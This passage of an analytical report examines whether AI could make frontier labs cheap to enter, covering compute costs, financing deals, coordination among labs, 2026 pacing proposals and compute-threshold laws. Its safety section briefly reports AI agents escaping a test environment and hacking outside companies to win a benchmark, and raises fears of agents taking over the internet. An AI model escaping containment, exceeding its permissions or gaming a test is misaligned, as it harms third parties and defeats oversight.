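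Investors seem to agree, since even Discovery Loop, which plans to have AI agents do much of its research, raised its money on its founders' track records. Investors look partly for evidence that they can trust a team with their money, and a rented model can't provide it because every other applicant can rent the same model.

Agents would show more convincingly that AI can replace these researchers by answering a range of unpublished research questions well enough that the original authors accepted most of the papers, without anyone steering the work or discarding the failures. Better scores on coding tests wouldn't show this. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on more papers, and Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat its own test. For methods that matter at the frontier, agents would also have to find improvements that still worked in much larger training runs.

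The clearest test would be a new lab whose staff had never worked at a leading one and whose only AI help came from models that anyone can rent or download. If that lab trained a model close to the frontier without distilling someone else's, AI would have replaced the expertise that new labs now have to hire.

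## Would computing power still keep new labs out?

If staff make up about 30% of a new lab's costs, AI that did all their work for free would save the lab only that 30%. The share could be somewhat higher, since 42% of Anthropic's spending in 2025 went on things other than compute, though not all of that was pay. Either saving is small compared with the growth in costs. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year, as the cost of the largest training runs did up to 2023, five months of growth would cancel a 30% saving.

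A real lab would save less, because the AI systems that replace its researchers need chips to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, but its growth suggests that a lab that replaces its staff with AI will spend part of the saved payroll on compute.

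### Better experiments need less compute

The 30% limit assumes that AI researchers would run the same experiments as the people they replaced. If they chose better ones, the lab could reach the same result with fewer chips.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight research tasks, such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Each model had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip, which costs about $80 at $2 an hour. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than the best human attempt, and it reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost of paying an expert.

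This seems to contradict the evidence that AI is poor at choosing what to try, probably because the model could check its score on these tasks after every experiment. The agents that wrote the rejected papers were also given a question, but they had no such score. The 2.3 figure is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Nobody has shown that good judgment in an $80 project carries over to experiments that cost millions.

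To illustrate roughly how much a gain like this could matter, suppose a new lab with no customers spends 30% of its budget on staff and divides the rest as OpenAI divided its research compute in 2024, with a tenth going to final training runs.

| Percentage of the original budget | Staff | Experiments | Final runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 30 | 63 | 7 | 100 |
| AI replaces staff at no cost | 0 | 63 | 7 | 70 |
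| Experiments also need 2.3 times less compute | 0 | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Experiments need 10 times less compute | 0 | 6 | 7 | 13 |

The saving could therefore be much larger than 30%. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so even the last row may not be far off for small tasks. But the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', doubled only every 14.6 months. An entrant needs to reach a given result quickly and also go beyond it, and the models are improving much faster at the first than at the second.

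Incumbents can use the same models. If a leader's experiments became ten times as efficient, it would probably run ten times as many, and the frontier would move further away from new labs.

### Can more research labour make up for fewer chips?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, then σ is 2. A common formula for combining the two inputs is:

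research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to compute. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, compute sets a limit that adding labour cannot raise. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches the form Greenblatt used for software progress, in which the two inputs are multiplied together.

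Consider an entrant with a tenth of the leader's compute, and give the two inputs equal weight.

| σ | Labour needed to match the leader | Most the entrant could achieve with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 times the leader's | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times the leader's | No limit |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | 20% of the leader's research effort |
| Close to 0 | No amount is enough | 10% of the leader's research effort |

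So cheap AI labour could open the frontier to entrants if σ is 2, and would do little for them if it is 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labs can replace compute with labour, using wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first model gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, implying that labour could easily replace compute. The second gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labs need compute and labour in fixed proportions.

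The two models give different results because they measure the research input differently. The first uses raw compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and labs shifted their spending towards it, as firms do when they can substitute a cheaper input for a more expensive one. The second uses the number of experiments close to frontier scale that a lab could afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to wages because frontier AI models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on the experiments, which suggests that labs couldn't do without them.

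Neither model is clearly right. The first uses better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and it did. The second assumes that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute. This fixes in advance the number of frontier experiments, which is one of the things the model is supposed to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. There were also only 27 observations.

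*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests labs could settle the matter by giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

Chan and colleagues point out that much also depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. Researchers can already predict some things about large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it. If AI learned to make reliable predictions from runs a thousandth of the size, an entrant could test many more ideas with the same chips.

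Limited compute could also slow the leading lab. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, extra AI labour can't keep research accelerating on a fixed stock of chips unless new ideas get easier to find as methods improve. They consider that exception fairly implausible. The conditions that would keep entrants out would therefore also make it harder for the first lab across the threshold to extend its lead.

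Once AI does the labour, even a high σ would help an entrant less than the table suggests. Human researchers can choose to join a small lab, and neolabs have made up for some of their disadvantage in compute this way. But AI researchers run on chips, so a lab with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many. In the formula, a lab with a tenth of both inputs gets a tenth of the research effort, whatever σ is. Automating research could therefore make compute matter more to an entrant, unless the entrant has better AI researchers or can learn from the leader's work.

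### The price of a gigawatt and the wait for it

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, assuming that a large American cloud company owns the site and uses grid power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost as high as $50 billion, according to The Information. Spread over the life of the equipment, Epoch AI's estimate comes to about $8.5 billion a year, including $0.9 billion of running costs. The yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if the chips last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven.

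Under Epoch AI's assumptions, electricity costs only about $600 million a year. Getting connected to the grid is harder than paying for the power. Ambition Capital's *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor's newsletter, reports that a new connection takes four to seven years in many of the main US markets for AI data centres, up from two to three years in 2024. One developer, QTS, paid $55.1 million to speed up a project by four months. A site can generate its own power instead, but Epoch AI expects this to raise the facility's cost.

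Data center construction can be quick. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. These times count from the start of construction, so they can leave out years of waiting for land, permits and power. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, was expected to take four to five years in all, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

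The largest data centres keep getting bigger while a new lab builds its own. Epoch AI's Ben Cottier finds that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, a lab that took two years to copy today's largest data centre would open it with less than a tenth of the capacity of the largest one at that time.

Chips are also in short supply. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A memory shortage therefore greatly affects the price of a finished chip. 404 Media's *The AI Compute Crunch Is Here (and It's Affecting the Entire Economy)* reports that AI's demand for compute is also affecting electricity prices and the consumer gadget market.

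### Patel's argument that compute will get more expensive

Patel argues in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that chip rents could rise steeply, whereas the collapse argument depends on compute getting cheaper every year. If an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, he argues, the chip could bring in as much money as the engineer earns. At current salaries, it would rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price, which is what customers pay to rent chips without a long commitment.

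Prices would normally bring out more supply, but Patel thinks supply can't respond quickly. He breaks the yearly growth in AI computing capacity into three parts:

1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (AI taking factory capacity from other products) ≈ 3

A shortage of the machines that print advanced chips will limit new factories until at least 2030. AI also can't keep taking capacity from phones and other devices, since Patel expects it to use 86% of one of the most advanced production processes by the end of 2027. Without the third factor, capacity would grow only about 1.7-fold a year.

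A lab with no revenue would then have to bid for chips against labs whose models make those chips very profitable. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, which Discovery Loop's seed round could cover. At $20 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $1.4 billion, more than the round raised.

Expensive compute would also help whoever had the best model. Suppose the leader's model needs one chip-hour for a job and an entrant's needs two. The leader can then charge up to $2 more for the job if a chip-hour costs $2, and up to $20 more if it costs $20. An entrant would therefore find it harder to compete by selling a slightly worse model at a discount when compute is expensive.

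Prices have moved in the direction Patel describes, but not nearly as far. He reports that spot prices rose more than 40% from their low in February 2026, and that Google pays SpaceX about twice the spot price. Large labs pay extra because they need secure chips in large blocks, and a new lab would need the same.

The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a chip will rent for close to what its work is worth. People pay far less for water than it is worth to them, because it is usually plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once. If many of them could do an engineer's job, competition would probably push the price of that work well below a human salary. Patel replies to this objection that skilled immigration doesn't generally lower wages in the long run, but he accepts that AI might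 add workers too quickly for that pattern to hold. One reader of his essay suggested that the $250,000 could fall to $50,000 once coding agents took over, which would still be three times the spot price.

His starting point also looks less secure now that Anthropic's sales growth has slowed. He had asked what would follow if the company's revenue kept growing tenfold a year while labs' compute only tripled. He wrote the essay in about two hours as an experiment, and he notes that people who predict lasting scarcity have often been wrong. In the long run, he expects robots to make computers so cheaply that the price falls again.

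In *Import AI 467*, Clark concludes from the essay that AI systems could bid up the price of computers, which people now think of as a commodity. But old capabilities would still get cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, even a tenfold rise in computer prices would only delay cheap copies of the threshold model by about 15 months. Higher prices would have a larger effect on a lab that wanted to train a better model.

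### How much compute the leading labs leave for others

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to organisations other than frontier labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that data centres were running the equivalent of about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025. The five labs with the most compute probably used less than half of that. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million, or 10–15% of the total allowing for uncertainty.

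An entrant with a tenth of OpenAI's compute would therefore need only about 1% of the world's supply. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 170,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion a year. All the money SSI has raised would cover roughly three or four years of that rent, while Thinking Machines' seed round would cover about eight months.

But the other half is already in use. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which advertisements and posts to show, and cloud companies have customers for theirs. An entrant would have to outbid these users, and even rich labs have struggled to get enough chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand in the spring, so its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a roughly 30% rise in chip rental prices in 2026.

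The share of compute left for others may also shrink soon. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their share grows by a third each year. They would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five. If Patel is right that growth in supply will slow to about 1.7-fold a year, and the two labs still managed to triple their compute each year, they would reach 80% in less than two and a half years. They couldn't continue at that pace, but an entrant would already have to compete with everyone else for the remaining 20%.

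### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

A new lab could avoid the up-front cost if someone else bought the chips and let it pay over time. Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic describes this arrangement at a very large scale. In November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. By the following summer, companies set up for the purpose had borrowed nearly that much.

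About $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips. A new company borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies the systems, covers much of any remaining loss.

| Part of the TPU debt | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
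|---|---|---|---|
| First senior part | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Second senior part | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior part | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

A further $15.2 billion is for five data-centre sites. Developers build the sites and rent them to Fluidstack, a data-centre company that supplies Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent.

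Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to hold back frontier compute soon, which is reasonable for Anthropic. But by The Information's account, executives of three companies that rent out chips think capital, rather than compute, is becoming the main bottleneck. Both could be right, since lenders may have plenty of money for a lab with fast-growing sales and much less for other labs.

### Could a newcomer borrow on the same terms?

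A newcomer almost certainly couldn't borrow $34.5 billion. Repaying it over five years at 6% would take about $8.2 billion a year, close to Anthropic's annual rate of sales when it announced the plan. Lenders could at least expect those sales to grow. A lab with no product would have to make the payments out of its investors' money, and everything SSI has raised would cover less than 18 months of them.

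A new lab would have more trouble finding lenders than paying a higher interest rate. The junior lenders charged 2.75 percentage points more than the second group of senior lenders, partly because they had no support from Broadcom and partly because they would be repaid last. Adding that much interest to the $24 billion would cost $660 million a year, which a successful lab could afford. But lenders provided only 13% of the TPU debt without a guarantee, and even they were relying on payments from a company with billions of dollars in sales.

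A newcomer would therefore need a guarantor. Suppliers have a reason to help because they profit from the chips. Google supports Anthropic even though the two compete, and Nvidia's investments in SSI and Thinking Machines show that suppliers will back labs with little or no revenue. At the same rate, a tenth as much equipment would cost a more manageable $820 million or so a year. That would give the entrant roughly 100 megawatts of compute, while OpenAI already had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

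The usual suppliers may also have less money to spare. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A cloud company that has to borrow to build its own data centres has less reason to take a risk on an unproven lab.

### Who could enter if only expertise became cheap

For the cost of entry to collapse, cheap AI researchers aren't enough. Either a lab must be able to replace most of its compute with better research that larger rivals can't quickly copy, or the compute needed at the frontier must stop growing faster than chips get cheaper. The evidence on substitution is too weak to support the first. The second could happen if leaders reached a ceiling or had to stop, but there is little sign of either in 2026. (The modest training runs that Kaplan described don't change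 this, because experiments are the larger expense.)

If expertise became cheap while compute stayed expensive, the companies that already own chips would benefit most. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, yet it was offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Amazon's best open-weight model was about six months behind despite the company's enormous data centres. Both companies seem to have enough chips but lack something else that AI researchers might supply.

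These companies would still have to decide whether training their own models was the best use of their chips. A cloud company that uses a chip itself gives up the rent it could charge a customer, and if Patel is right, that rent will rise. SpaceX already earns more from leasing chips to Anthropic and Google than its AI business used to earn in total. A chip maker such as Nvidia faces a similar choice, and training its own models would also put it in competition with its best customers.

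Governments have less need to earn a return, and some could afford a gigawatt at $38 billion. Electricity supply would limit how far most of them could expand. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centres would take about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. One gigawatt would take only about 3% of Britain's, so a medium-sized country could host one frontier lab. Keeping up would be much harder if the leading labs went on to use ten gigawatts each, as OpenAI plans to do in 2027.

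## How the cost of entry affects rivalry, safety and regulation

If the frontier stays expensive to reach, a few rich labs will largely decide how fast and how carefully AI advances. If the cost collapses, dozens of labs will share that decision, and no single lab will have much influence over it. A small group can more easily agree to slow down, but it also has more power over everyone else. The frontier has never consisted of only two labs or of fifty, so any comparison relies heavily on theory.

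### Four labs or fifty

Prices would probably be lower with more labs. In Cournot's model, the gap between price and running cost is about ten times as large with four firms as with fifty. But high entry costs don't guarantee high prices, as the price war of 2024 showed.

The effect on the speed of releases is harder to predict. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything, and each team can move faster by skimping on safety. In their model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. But this applies to a race with one big prize. If fifty labs could match any new AI model within weeks, being first would be worth much less, and a lab would have less reason to rush.

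Large labs can pay for safety work more easily. A $100 million safety programme would have been less than 1% of Anthropic's expenses in 2025, but about 16% of Z.ai's yearly spending. Small labs can copy published safety methods, but they still have to test their own models. A rich lab can also afford to stop training for a while, whereas a lab in a price war might not survive a long pause. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

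The number of labs probably matters most for the chance of an agreement. Suppose n similar labs agree to limit their research and share the industry's profit equally. A lab that cheats takes the whole profit until the others notice, and then the agreement collapses and nobody makes any. If labs discount future profits at a yearly rate r, cheating doesn't pay as long as the others notice it within a time T:

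T = −ln(1 − 1/n) / r

If r is 0.5, a lab values profit a year from now about 40% less than profit today, which seems reasonable in an industry that changes this fast.

| Number of labs | Longest time that cheating can go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 17 months |
| 4 | 7 months |
| 9 | 3 months |
| 50 | 15 days |

Inspectors who could detect cheating within a month could sustain an agreement among four or nine labs, but not fifty. This calculation leaves out the labs' fear of an accident, which would help them keep their word. It also leaves out the possibility that a few months of secret progress would give the cheater a permanent lead, in which case even two labs might not trust each other.

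### The power of a small group

A group small enough to agree on safety could also agree on prices, or on who may use its models. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) calls this kind of influence "private governance", meaning that a company's contracts and technical choices set terms that the people affected can't negotiate. Marciniak considers the risk to people's rights greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. Having more labs mainly helps by making providers easier to replace. It could also help outsiders check the labs' claims, since universities can't study frontier systems properly without the compute to reproduce them.

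Amodei told Patel he was sceptical that labs would keep each other's AI in check, as some people hope, however many labs there were. One person or one AI model might be able to cause damage that everyone else together couldn't prevent, for example with a biological weapon. Having more labs doesn't protect anyone from the least careful one, though it does protect customers from an overbearing company.

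### Suppliers who are also investors and rivals

The need for capital already limits how independent the labs are. Google owns part of Anthropic, sells it computing power and competes with it. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Marciniak points out that customers can choose among several models that all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the cloud companies had received equity, rights to a share of revenue and, in some cases, rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The labs had to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could restrict other developers' access to compute, give the cloud companies sensitive information about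 the labs and make it harder for a lab to change supplier.

British and European authorities mostly asked whether the deals were mergers.

| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, cleared in September 2024 |
| CMA | Amazon and Anthropic | Outside its merger powers, September 2024 |
| CMA | Google and Anthropic | Outside its merger powers, November 2024 |
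| CMA | Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside its merger powers, March 2025 |
| European Commission | Microsoft and OpenAI | Not a merger, 2024 |
| European Commission | Microsoft and Inflection | Dropped in September 2024 |

Merger law applies when one firm gains control of another or enough influence over it. A lab can depend on a supplier for chips, money and customers without meeting that test. The CMA accepted that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI, but not that it had gained control, and said its decision did not rule out competition concerns. The European Commission regarded Microsoft's deal with Inflection as a merger in substance, but dropped the case after a court ruling led national governments to withdraw their requests for a review.

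Forcing large technology companies to sell their stakes in AI labs could also hurt the labs. In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice first asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. It dropped the demand in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise capital. When entry costs billions of dollars, a regulator that forces a powerful investor out of a lab may leave the market with one fewer competitor.

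Labs also have to pay for their capital, which puts pressure on them to keep selling. The infrastructure payments Anthropic owes within a year are slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its cash reserves and the proceeds of its share sale could cover roughly three years of such payments, so it could afford to slow down, but its new shareholders might object. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern about safety is genuine, but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the share sale.

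### If one cautious lab stops

People who work at frontier labs often defend their work by arguing that if a cautious lab stopped, its customers would go to a competitor, which would build the same technology less carefully. The world would be no safer, and the cautious lab would have lost its influence.

Amodei makes a version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also argues that Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by publishing its methods and setting an example. He asks new employees who turned down other companies because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell those companies why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, the companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice.

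The argument gets stronger as entry gets cheaper and the number of firms grows. In Cournot's model, if one of two equal firms leaves, total sales fall by 25% even after the other expands. If one of four leaves, they fall by 6%, and if one of fifty leaves, by 0.04%. Cheap entry would also let a new firm quickly replace one that left. At today's costs, that would take years and many billions of dollars, so mainly existing labs would have to fill the gap.

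But those labs are close behind. If the leader stopped, the frontier would stop advancing only until the next lab caught up, which might take weeks or months. If every leading American lab stopped, Chinese developers would need about seven months on average to catch up at their usual pace. The frontier might then advance more slowly, because followers learn much from leaders. In Gan's model, a follower that had caught up would progress at only 19% of its initial pace.

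How a lab stops also affects who gets its resources. If Anthropic closed, its researchers could join other labs, and its suppliers would try to rent their chips to others. A successor could find more hardware elsewhere, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading labs together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A lab that instead kept selling its current models but did less research would keep its staff, chips and customers from going to less careful competitors.

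Critics also reply that every lab can make the same argument about the others, so it can't show that all of them should continue, and shows at most that they should stop together. They add that the argument leaves out how much a leading lab speeds up its competitors, although Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". And if Anthropic's example is as influential as he says, a pause by Anthropic might spread too. His best answer is probably that a company can adopt a safety practice that attracts job candidates without giving up much, but could lose its lead by pausing.

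The replacement argument is therefore weaker today than it would be if costs collapsed. It is still a fairly strong argument against one lab stopping alone, because competitors are only months behind, but a much weaker one against an agreement that covers all of them.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

Most of the 2026 proposals asked for such an agreement. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", with support from the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI (The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*). The number of signatories later rose to about 1,337. Clark, who signed it, reports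 that they include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, and co-founders and chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The statement called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague.

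The signatories say that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They want society to be able to gain time, but say that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. OpenAI's Leo Gao compared such an acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

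In September, Amodei set out a fuller plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to advance much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

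Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with access like an employee's, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with countries such as China. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei acknowledged that the second was "legally challenging" without government support. The small number of labs makes an agreement practical but also makes it look like a cartel, and competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

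A September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026) also urged the labs to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models' capability and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He suggested basing the limits partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied by publishing Anthropic's figures too, but warned that the measure had drawbacks as a basis for limits, including that it doesn't reflect what a model learns in post-training.

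In his November essay, Amodei also proposed legislation that would include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits to prevent unrestrained self-improvement by AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. They may have a better chance in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, though the White House may still resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

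### Would a slowdown suit the incumbents?

In *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), the business analyst Ben Thompson argues that proposals to slow AI progress would solve several business problems for the leading labs, although he believes that concern about safety motivates the proposals. Models have improved so quickly that other parts of the business have fallen behind, creating gaps that he calls overhangs. Slower progress would give the labs time to close them. Thompson had expected the labs to profit from combining their models with their own harnesses, the software that lets a model act as an agent. He has become less sure, partly because Microsoft now runs several companies' models in its own harness.

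The labs' finances support part of his case. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that labs log how they use their chips, so auditors can check that they have moved compute away from capabilities research. In the paper's example, this research falls from 66% of a lab's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. If the lab in Amodei's earlier example could cut its $10 billion of training costs in the same proportion, it would break even instead of losing $7 billion. A lab that couldn't cancel its chip contracts could use the chips to serve more customers.

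But the leaders would gain a lasting benefit only if the limits also held back the labs behind them. When a model stops improving, it soon has cheap competitors. Under Pachocki's proposal, an entrant could catch up while the leaders waited at a limit, and the cost of reaching the frontier would fall. A rule that limited how fast each lab could improve from its current position would instead preserve the leaders' advantage. Employees of Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence also signed the July statement, which is some evidence that the statement wasn't only a plan to protect incumbents.

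Karpf objects instead that every part of Amodei's plan benefits Anthropic and that the company could abandon it whenever it became inconvenient. He doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent when they could earn far more by joining its staff. Amodei modeled the evaluators on bank supervisors, who have authority because governments require banks to admit them. This is a good argument against voluntary evaluators but less persuasive against the whole plan, because Amodei asked governments in September to require other labs to take the plan's first step, and proposed legislation in November.

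### Laws that count training compute

Lawmakers need a way to regulate frontier labs without burdening every software company. Amodei has often argued for sparing small companies that aren't at the frontier, according to Lawfare. Training compute is a convenient test because developers can measure it before they know what a model can do. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

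California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Some of the best models of 2026 appear to fall below the compute threshold.

| Model | Training operations | Above 10^26? |
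|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10^26 (outside estimate) | Yes |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Less than 10^26 (Kaplan) | No |
| Thinking Machines' Inkling | About 1.1 × 10^25, pre-training only | Probably not |

Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because a single Claude model above the threshold would be enough. But the law's duties for each new frontier model might not apply to several models that advanced the frontier. The law also didn't cover the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

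A fixed threshold covers less each year as methods improve. Researchers disagree about how fast this happens. An older estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, while Ho and colleagues put the factor at about six. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gives a range of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025. The table shows what it would take to match a model that originally needed 10^26 operations and $140 million.

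| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations after two years | Cost after two years, at today's chip prices |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 16-fold | 3.9 × 10^23 | $550,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | $39,000 |

If a model were dangerous enough to regulate in 2026, one with the same abilities would be just as dangerous in 2028, but even at the slowest rate the law would no longer cover it. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but a threshold of $3.9 million a run would cover many small companies and universities. The regulator would then have to inspect far more developers, most of them harmless.

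International agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips have the same problem. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) calls Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for such agreements, because a group with a small, unmonitored cluster might soon be able to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and that much depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that matching Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the newest methods. That would make the problem less urgent, but it would return as methods improved.

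Rules based on a company's size or name would weaken if entry became cheap. Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars but has no product, so it could reach the frontier before it had $500 million in revenue. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was well below that. A voluntary agreement among named companies wouldn't bind a lab founded the following year. Rules based on what a model can do would stay effective longer, but the regulator would still have to find and test the model, possibly after its developer had published the weights.

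Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that, in the short run, the limited number of companies makes it possible to require all of them to align their models and block help with biological weapons. He agreed that this "doesn't solve the problem in the long run", particularly if AI's ability to build AI spreads. He said the world would then need a way to govern a very large number of people, companies and AI systems without giving up civil liberties. He suggested that such governance would probably include AI systems that watch for threats such as bioterrorism, but he didn't claim to know how to set it up.
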